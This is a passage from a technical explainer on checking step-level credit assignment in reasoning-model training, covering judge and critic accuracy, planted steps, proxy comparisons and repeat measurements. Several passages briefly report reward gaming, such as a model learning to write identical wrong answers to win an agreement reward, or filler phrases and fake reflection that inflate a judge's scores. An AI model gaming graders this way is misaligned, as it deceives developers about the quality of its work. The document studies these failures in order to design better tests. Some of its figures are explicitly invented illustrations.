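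DRACO drops criteria that every attempt passes, which also gives some protection but can hide the problem. If all six attempts satisfy a criterion with the same empty phrase, DRACO drops the criterion and training stops rewarding the phrase, but nothing discourages the model from using it.

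## Checking whether credit landed on the right steps

Each method so far assigns a number to every step in the trace, but good training results don't prove that those numbers are right. The easiest check would be to ask a reader, human or machine, which steps mattered, but this only works if readers can tell.

### What a judge can tell from the text

Du and colleagues used reruns to measure the self-advantage of each step in mathematics traces from a small Qwen model with thinking mode off. Only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. The researchers then gave four Qwen models, including the one that had written the traces, the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked each model to rate the step's advantage between −1 and 1.

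Only about 2% of the steps in Du and colleagues' traces were consequential, so a judge that called every step unimportant would be 98% accurate without finding any of them. They therefore used PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is calculated by ranking the steps by the judge's ratings and going down the list. At each point, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps found so far. PR-AUC is roughly the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1. If a ten-step trace has two consequential steps and the judge ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the score is about 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.02 on Du and colleagues' traces.

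Even a perfect judge would score less than 1, because the labels come from a limited number of reruns and are partly luck. To estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, the researchers split the reruns into two halves, then labelled the steps using one half and ranked them using the other. This ranking scored about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of that. When the researchers instead asked the judges for the probability of reaching the final answer at each point and calculated the advantages from those probabilities, the judges did even worse, and none clearly beat chance.

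Training helped. The researchers turned the same four models into critics by training them on steps whose values they had already measured.

| Traces ending in | Critics' PR-AUC | Ceiling | Precision in the critics' top 0.5% of steps | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| A correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% | 72% |

Du and colleagues caution that the results for wrong answers may overstate the critics' ability, because the consequential step in those traces is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. A critic reading the start-up trace could likewise score well by flagging "I recommend staying". The critics did poorly on correct answers, where the consequential steps are the insights a developer would most want to reinforce, and larger critics did little better than small ones.

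These figures are about what moved the model to its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. When the researchers counted only correct answers as successes, which is closer to what we want for advice, the critics' overall scores fell to between 0.028 and 0.092, against a ceiling of 0.60. The best judge scored 0.013, compared with 0.005 for chance.

The information a judge model lacks about which steps matter may be inside the reasoning model. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* compared a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with small classifiers that take the reasoning model's internal activity as input. The classifiers distinguished important steps from removable ones at least 80% of the time, and the judge did so at most 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The labels came from a method that also uses the model's internals, which may have favoured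 the classifiers, although the paper reports a control with other labels.

Judges also do poorly at identifying which step caused an agent to fail. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, cites a benchmark on which the best judges named the right step only about 14% of the time.

### What people can tell from the text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people with university degrees a similar task. The traces came from two reasoning models working on 15 grade-school mathematics problems. To find what caused a target sentence, the researchers deleted each earlier sentence on its own and had the model write the target again with no randomness. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one counted as a cause.

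Each of the 50 questions showed the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which was a cause. Participants also saw how the target would change if the cause were removed. They chose correctly 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. Participants who took longer or had a technical background did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

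In one example, a problem says that James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The test found that its cause was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that cue, the model began planning instead. Most readers would expect the cause to be an earlier sentence that repeats the 60 metres, but the model didn't need it because it could still read the distance in the problem.

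The result is good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence leads to another, but weaker evidence about which steps change an answer. The models solved all of these problems, so few of the sentences may have affected the answer.

A clearer layout might not make a model's reasoning easier to check. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six formats for presenting that reasoning. People preferred formats built around plans and subproblems, but plain traces helped them more in checking the answer. With the preferred formats, people also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often.

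If reading isn't enough, the credits need an experimental test. Several tests are possible even though career advice has no checker.

### Hiding a checker

A developer can test this on math problems, which have a checker, by crediting the steps using only the proxy and then comparing those credits with the true advantages calculated using the checker. The two calculations should use separate reruns. If they share reruns, a lucky batch of good answers after a step raises both figures, and the proxy looks more accurate than it is. Gandhi and colleagues did not check DRACO's step credits this way.

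The result depends on how we compare the two sets of credits. *Back to the Definition* (2026) defines the error of a step-credit method as its mean squared distance from the true advantage:

error = E[(credit − A)²]

A developer should check how well the credits rank the steps as well as their mean squared error, because a method that gives every step zero credit can have a lower error than a useful one. Suppose 2% of steps have an advantage of 0.31 and the rest have none. The method that gives every step zero credit has a mean squared error of about 0.002. A method that is right on average, but has a standard error of 0.1 from using 50 reruns per point, has a mean squared error of 0.01, about five times as large.

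Ranking unfinished answers correctly isn't enough either. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that process reward models often overestimate the chance of eventual success, and notes that a model can do this and still rank partial answers perfectly. But step credit is a difference between two values. Imagine a reward model that reports the square root of the true chance:

| Step | True chance | True advantage | Reported chance | Reported credit |
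|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 → 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.64 → 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.10 |

The four reported chances are in the right order, but the model gives step A twice as much credit as step B, even though B is worth more.

A proxy can also pass this test and fail later, as agreement among answers does. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model rewarded for agreement had learned to write identical wrong answers after 150 training steps. A developer would therefore need to repeat the comparison during training.

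### Planting steps with a known effect

Another test is to plant a step whose effect we already know and see whether the method finds it. This is cleanest in a simulation, such as the one Shah built, where a failure occurs only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method tested used Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all the combinations of other steps that could be held fixed. It gave those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about zero, for a total close to the true 0.91.

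This simulation also shows that the right credit depends on the definition. The true total of 0.91 implies that each faulty step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of failure is therefore 0.09 at the start, 0.30 after one mistake and 1 after both, which gives advantages of 0.21 and 0.70. Shapley values split the same total equally between the two steps, while advantage puts most of the blame on the step that made failure certain. A test built on Shapley values would therefore wrongly fail a method that measures advantage.

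Harmful steps are harder to plant in real traces because models can recover from them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models on problems the models had already solved. They inserted faulty reasoning, invented facts, random characters or passages from Wikipedia, and let each model continue eight times. The models usually still reached the right answer, especially the larger ones. Paraphrasing the reasoning, which should have been harmless, lowered accuracy and removed expressions of doubt that seem to help models correct themselves. A developer who plants a step meant to be harmful therefore needs to measure its effect before using it in other tests.

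We can avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only the trace that the judge sees, so that the planted text can't affect the answer's quality. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, did this with factual questions by adding four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. When GPT-4o was the judge, the pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the statements at the start, but only to 39.2% with them at the end. A credit method using this judge could give the opening statements a 30-point penalty even though they didn't change the answer.

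For the start-up trace, the most useful steps to plant would sound persuasive but add nothing to the argument. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) describes how to write fake reflection, which starts with one view, includes a claim to have reconsidered, and ends by supporting a wrong answer. We could add "At first I leaned towards leaving, but after careful reflection I see it differently" and keep the advice word for word, so any rise in the judge's score would be an error.

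This test catches only the tricks that someone thinks of planting. Over thousands of training steps, a model may learn sentences that fool the judge better than anything a researcher would write. A judge that never sees the trace would also pass, even if the same phrases would sway it in the answer.

### Comparing proxies with different faults

The next test uses the career advice itself. We credit the same steps using several proxies that should make different mistakes, and look at where they disagree. The figures below are invented. They show how much each step changes a proxy's score, which runs from 0 to 1, with a standard error of about 0.03.

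| Step | User approval | Rubric judge | Match with an expert's "wait" | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Savings cover six weeks | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| A flat refusal could hurt the friend | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Reassuring summary | +0.12 | +0.03 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| Recommends staying | +0.02 | 0.00 | −0.20 | +0.04 |

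User approval and simulated hindsight produce largely opposite rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.7. We can't tell from the correlation which ranking to believe, so we have to examine the reasoning steps themselves.

The savings sentence does well on three proxies, though the +0.05 could be noise. It doesn't do well on user approval, because this user hopes to hear "go". The sentence probably improved the advice, but if the rubric's author, the expert and the simulator's builder all value security, their agreement may only reflect that shared preference.

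The friendship step may have received two low scores because both measures miss its value. Users tend to undervalue advice that considers the other person, and a simulator that predicts only the user's income can't account for damage to a friendship. We could check by having the simulator predict the effect on the friendship as well. If the step's credit then rises, the earlier score of +0.01 wasn't evidence against it.

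The reassuring summary scores highest on the two proxies that take the answer's wording into account and lowest on the two that depend only on the decision, which suggests that its credit comes from its tone. We could test this by rewriting the final answers in a flat tone and having users rate them again. The −0.25 is not strong evidence of harm, because an expert who preferred staying would have given the summary a large positive credit.

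Credit for the recommendation also depends on the expert. More reruns won't settle the disagreement, because it is about what counts as good advice. The restatement scores about zero on every proxy, but that doesn't mean it's useless, since the model may write it nearly every time.

Averaging the columns would hide all this. It gives the savings and friendship steps the same credit, 0.05, and lets the expert's column dominate because its numbers are largest. Averaging also removes only the errors that the proxies don't share. If k proxies each have error variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

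σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, four proxies reduce the variance to 0.625σ², and no number of proxies can bring it below 0.5σ².

This is why four different kinds of proxy are better than four language models applying one rubric. Changing the model makes some difference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the choice of judge affected the trained model even with a fixed rubric, and it uses the spread among several judges as part of the training signal. *Checking the Checkers* found that 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85% in balanced accuracy on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items (guessing gives 50%). But judges can agree on a mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues counted a criterion as met only if all three of their leading models agreed, and still called the panel a stronger reference, not the truth. Measured against human graders, the panel's members scored about 80 out of 100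 on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives.

### Replacing the top-ranked steps

If a method has found the steps that improve advice, replacing those steps should make the advice worse. For each of several hundred questions, we take the top-ranked step in the trace and have the model write two new answers, one continuing from just after the step and one from just before it. Experts then judge which answer is better without seeing the traces or knowing which answer is which. We do the same with a randomly chosen step from a similar position.

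The experts must be new to the project. If they also wrote the rubric or supplied the reward model's training data, they may prefer the same answers for the same mistaken reasons.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* shows why it is essential to compare any ranking of steps with a random order. The paper tried removing steps from mathematics traces, starting with those ranked least important, and kept any step the model needed to reach the right answer. Across five models and two sets of problems, an average of 37% of the trace remained when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps, compared with 28% when the order was random. Gemini's ranking did worse than the random order in all ten comparisons. A ranking based on the model's internals left 25%, only slightly less than the random order.

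This test needs a manageable number of expert verdicts. If answers with the top-ranked step win 65% of the time and answers with a random step win 55%, about 370 pairs of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That tests the method as a whole, whereas checking one step in one trace would take hundreds of verdicts for that step alone.

How we replace a step has to match the kind of credit we are testing. An advantage compares the step with what the model would normally do, so to check one, we should leave the model free to write the same step again. To check counterfactual importance, we have to rule out steps with the same meaning, including later ones, because Macar and colleagues found that removed ideas often return. In the earlier example where the model mentions the savings 90% of the time, letting it rewrite the step freely would show an effect of 0.05, while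 forcing it to leave out the savings would show an effect of 0.5.

Experts can also disagree about the advice. If 60% of them prefer the answer with the friendship step, the test shows that the step affects their verdicts, but the other 40% may have different priorities.

### Repeating the measurement

All of these comparisons need a measure of noise, which we can get by repeating the attribution. Du and colleagues split their reruns into two halves and compared the results. With their changepoint method, an effect had the same direction in both halves more than 98% of the time, and its size shrank by at most 7% in the second half. When they instead tested each pair of neighbouring points separately, the direction matched only 51% to 69% of the time, and the effects shrank by 41% to 85%. A developer who relied on those separate tests would often reward a step that had no effect.

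Credit from a single attempt can be even less stable. *AdaStep* (2026) describes a task that required an agent to cool an object. The agent cleaned the object in each of four attempts. An existing method, GiGPO, gave the cleaning an advantage of 4.13 in the attempt that succeeded and −0.74 in each of the three that failed, although the action was the same every time and only the later steps differed.

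Reporting a range with each estimated value shows how precise the estimate is. Three successes in five reruns and 30 in 50 both suggest a value of 0.6, but the 95% range is about 0.22 to 0.88 for five reruns and 0.46 to 0.72 for 50, assuming every value was equally likely beforehand. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a process reward model to predict both a chance of success and how certain that estimate is, so that a developer can tell a well-supported score from a guess.

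The repeat should cover everything that could vary, including writing the rubric if the method generates its own. New reruns show how much the scores depend on chance in the model's continuations, and regrading the same answers shows how inconsistent the judge is. The correlation r between two complete repeats also sets a noise ceiling for the comparisons above. If the errors in the repeats are independent, even the true values of the quantity being measured would correlate at only √r with either repeat. With r = 0.49, the best possible correlation is 0.7, so a proxy that reaches 0.6 is doing well.

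Repeating a measurement can't reveal a consistent bias, however, such as a judge's habit of overrating reassurance.

### From mathematics to career advice

Only the hidden checker compares credits with true advantages, and only on tasks that already have a checker. Whether the result applies to advice depends partly on the kind of fault. A method that uses too few reruns or reverses the order of steps A and B will do so on any subject.

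Some habits of judges may also carry over, though this can fail to show up in the usual measure. Tu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, judge answers with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. Their results let us calculate t − f, the factor by which steady grading errors shrink a step's credit.

| | Arithmetic, answer only | Arithmetic, with reasoning | Facts, answer only | Facts, with reasoning |
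|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were correct | 75% | 95% | 58% | 33% |
| Right answers passed (t) | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Wrong answers passed (f) | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| t − f | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Seeing the reasoning raised the judge's share of correct verdicts on arithmetic and lowered it on facts. But 94% of the arithmetic answers were right, so a judge could score 94% by passing everything. On both subjects, seeing the reasoning made the judge pass most wrong answers, and t − f fell by about the same amount. A developer who had calculated t − f on arithmetic would have predicted that the judge would do worse on facts.

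The arithmetic figures come from only 30 wrong answers, and the pattern doesn't hold for every judge. For the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, seeing the reasoning raised t − f from 0.46 to 0.52 on facts but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.06 on arithmetic. Error rates also vary by subject, even with the same method. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a weak judge had 10.3% false positives on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones.

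The differences between advice and mathematics matter more than these percentages. A judge can redo a calculation, but it can't find out how the user's year at the start-up would go, so it may rely more on tone when grading advice. The changepoint method may also do worse on advice, where considerations can build up gradually. Tests on mathematics also can't show that a rubric's author cares more about security than friendship, because that preference doesn't affect the answer to an equation.

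A method's failure on mathematics should therefore count for more than a success. There are exceptions, since a judge that can't follow a geometry proof may still identify why a flat refusal would hurt a friend. But if a method credits the wrong steps when the answers are clear-cut, we need a specific reason to trust it on advice.

A developer could also measure how quickly accuracy declines as tasks become less like mathematics. They would tune the method on mathematics, then test it unchanged on contract review, medical questions with settled answers, and moral anecdotes where nearly everyone agrees. If its credits correlated with the true advantages at 0.6 in mathematics, 0.4 in contract review and 0.1 on the anecdotes, the developer would have little reason to use it on the start-up question. If the correlation stayed near 0.6 throughout, the case for using it would be much better, although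 the anecdotes would still not include the disputes over values that make career advice hard to grade.
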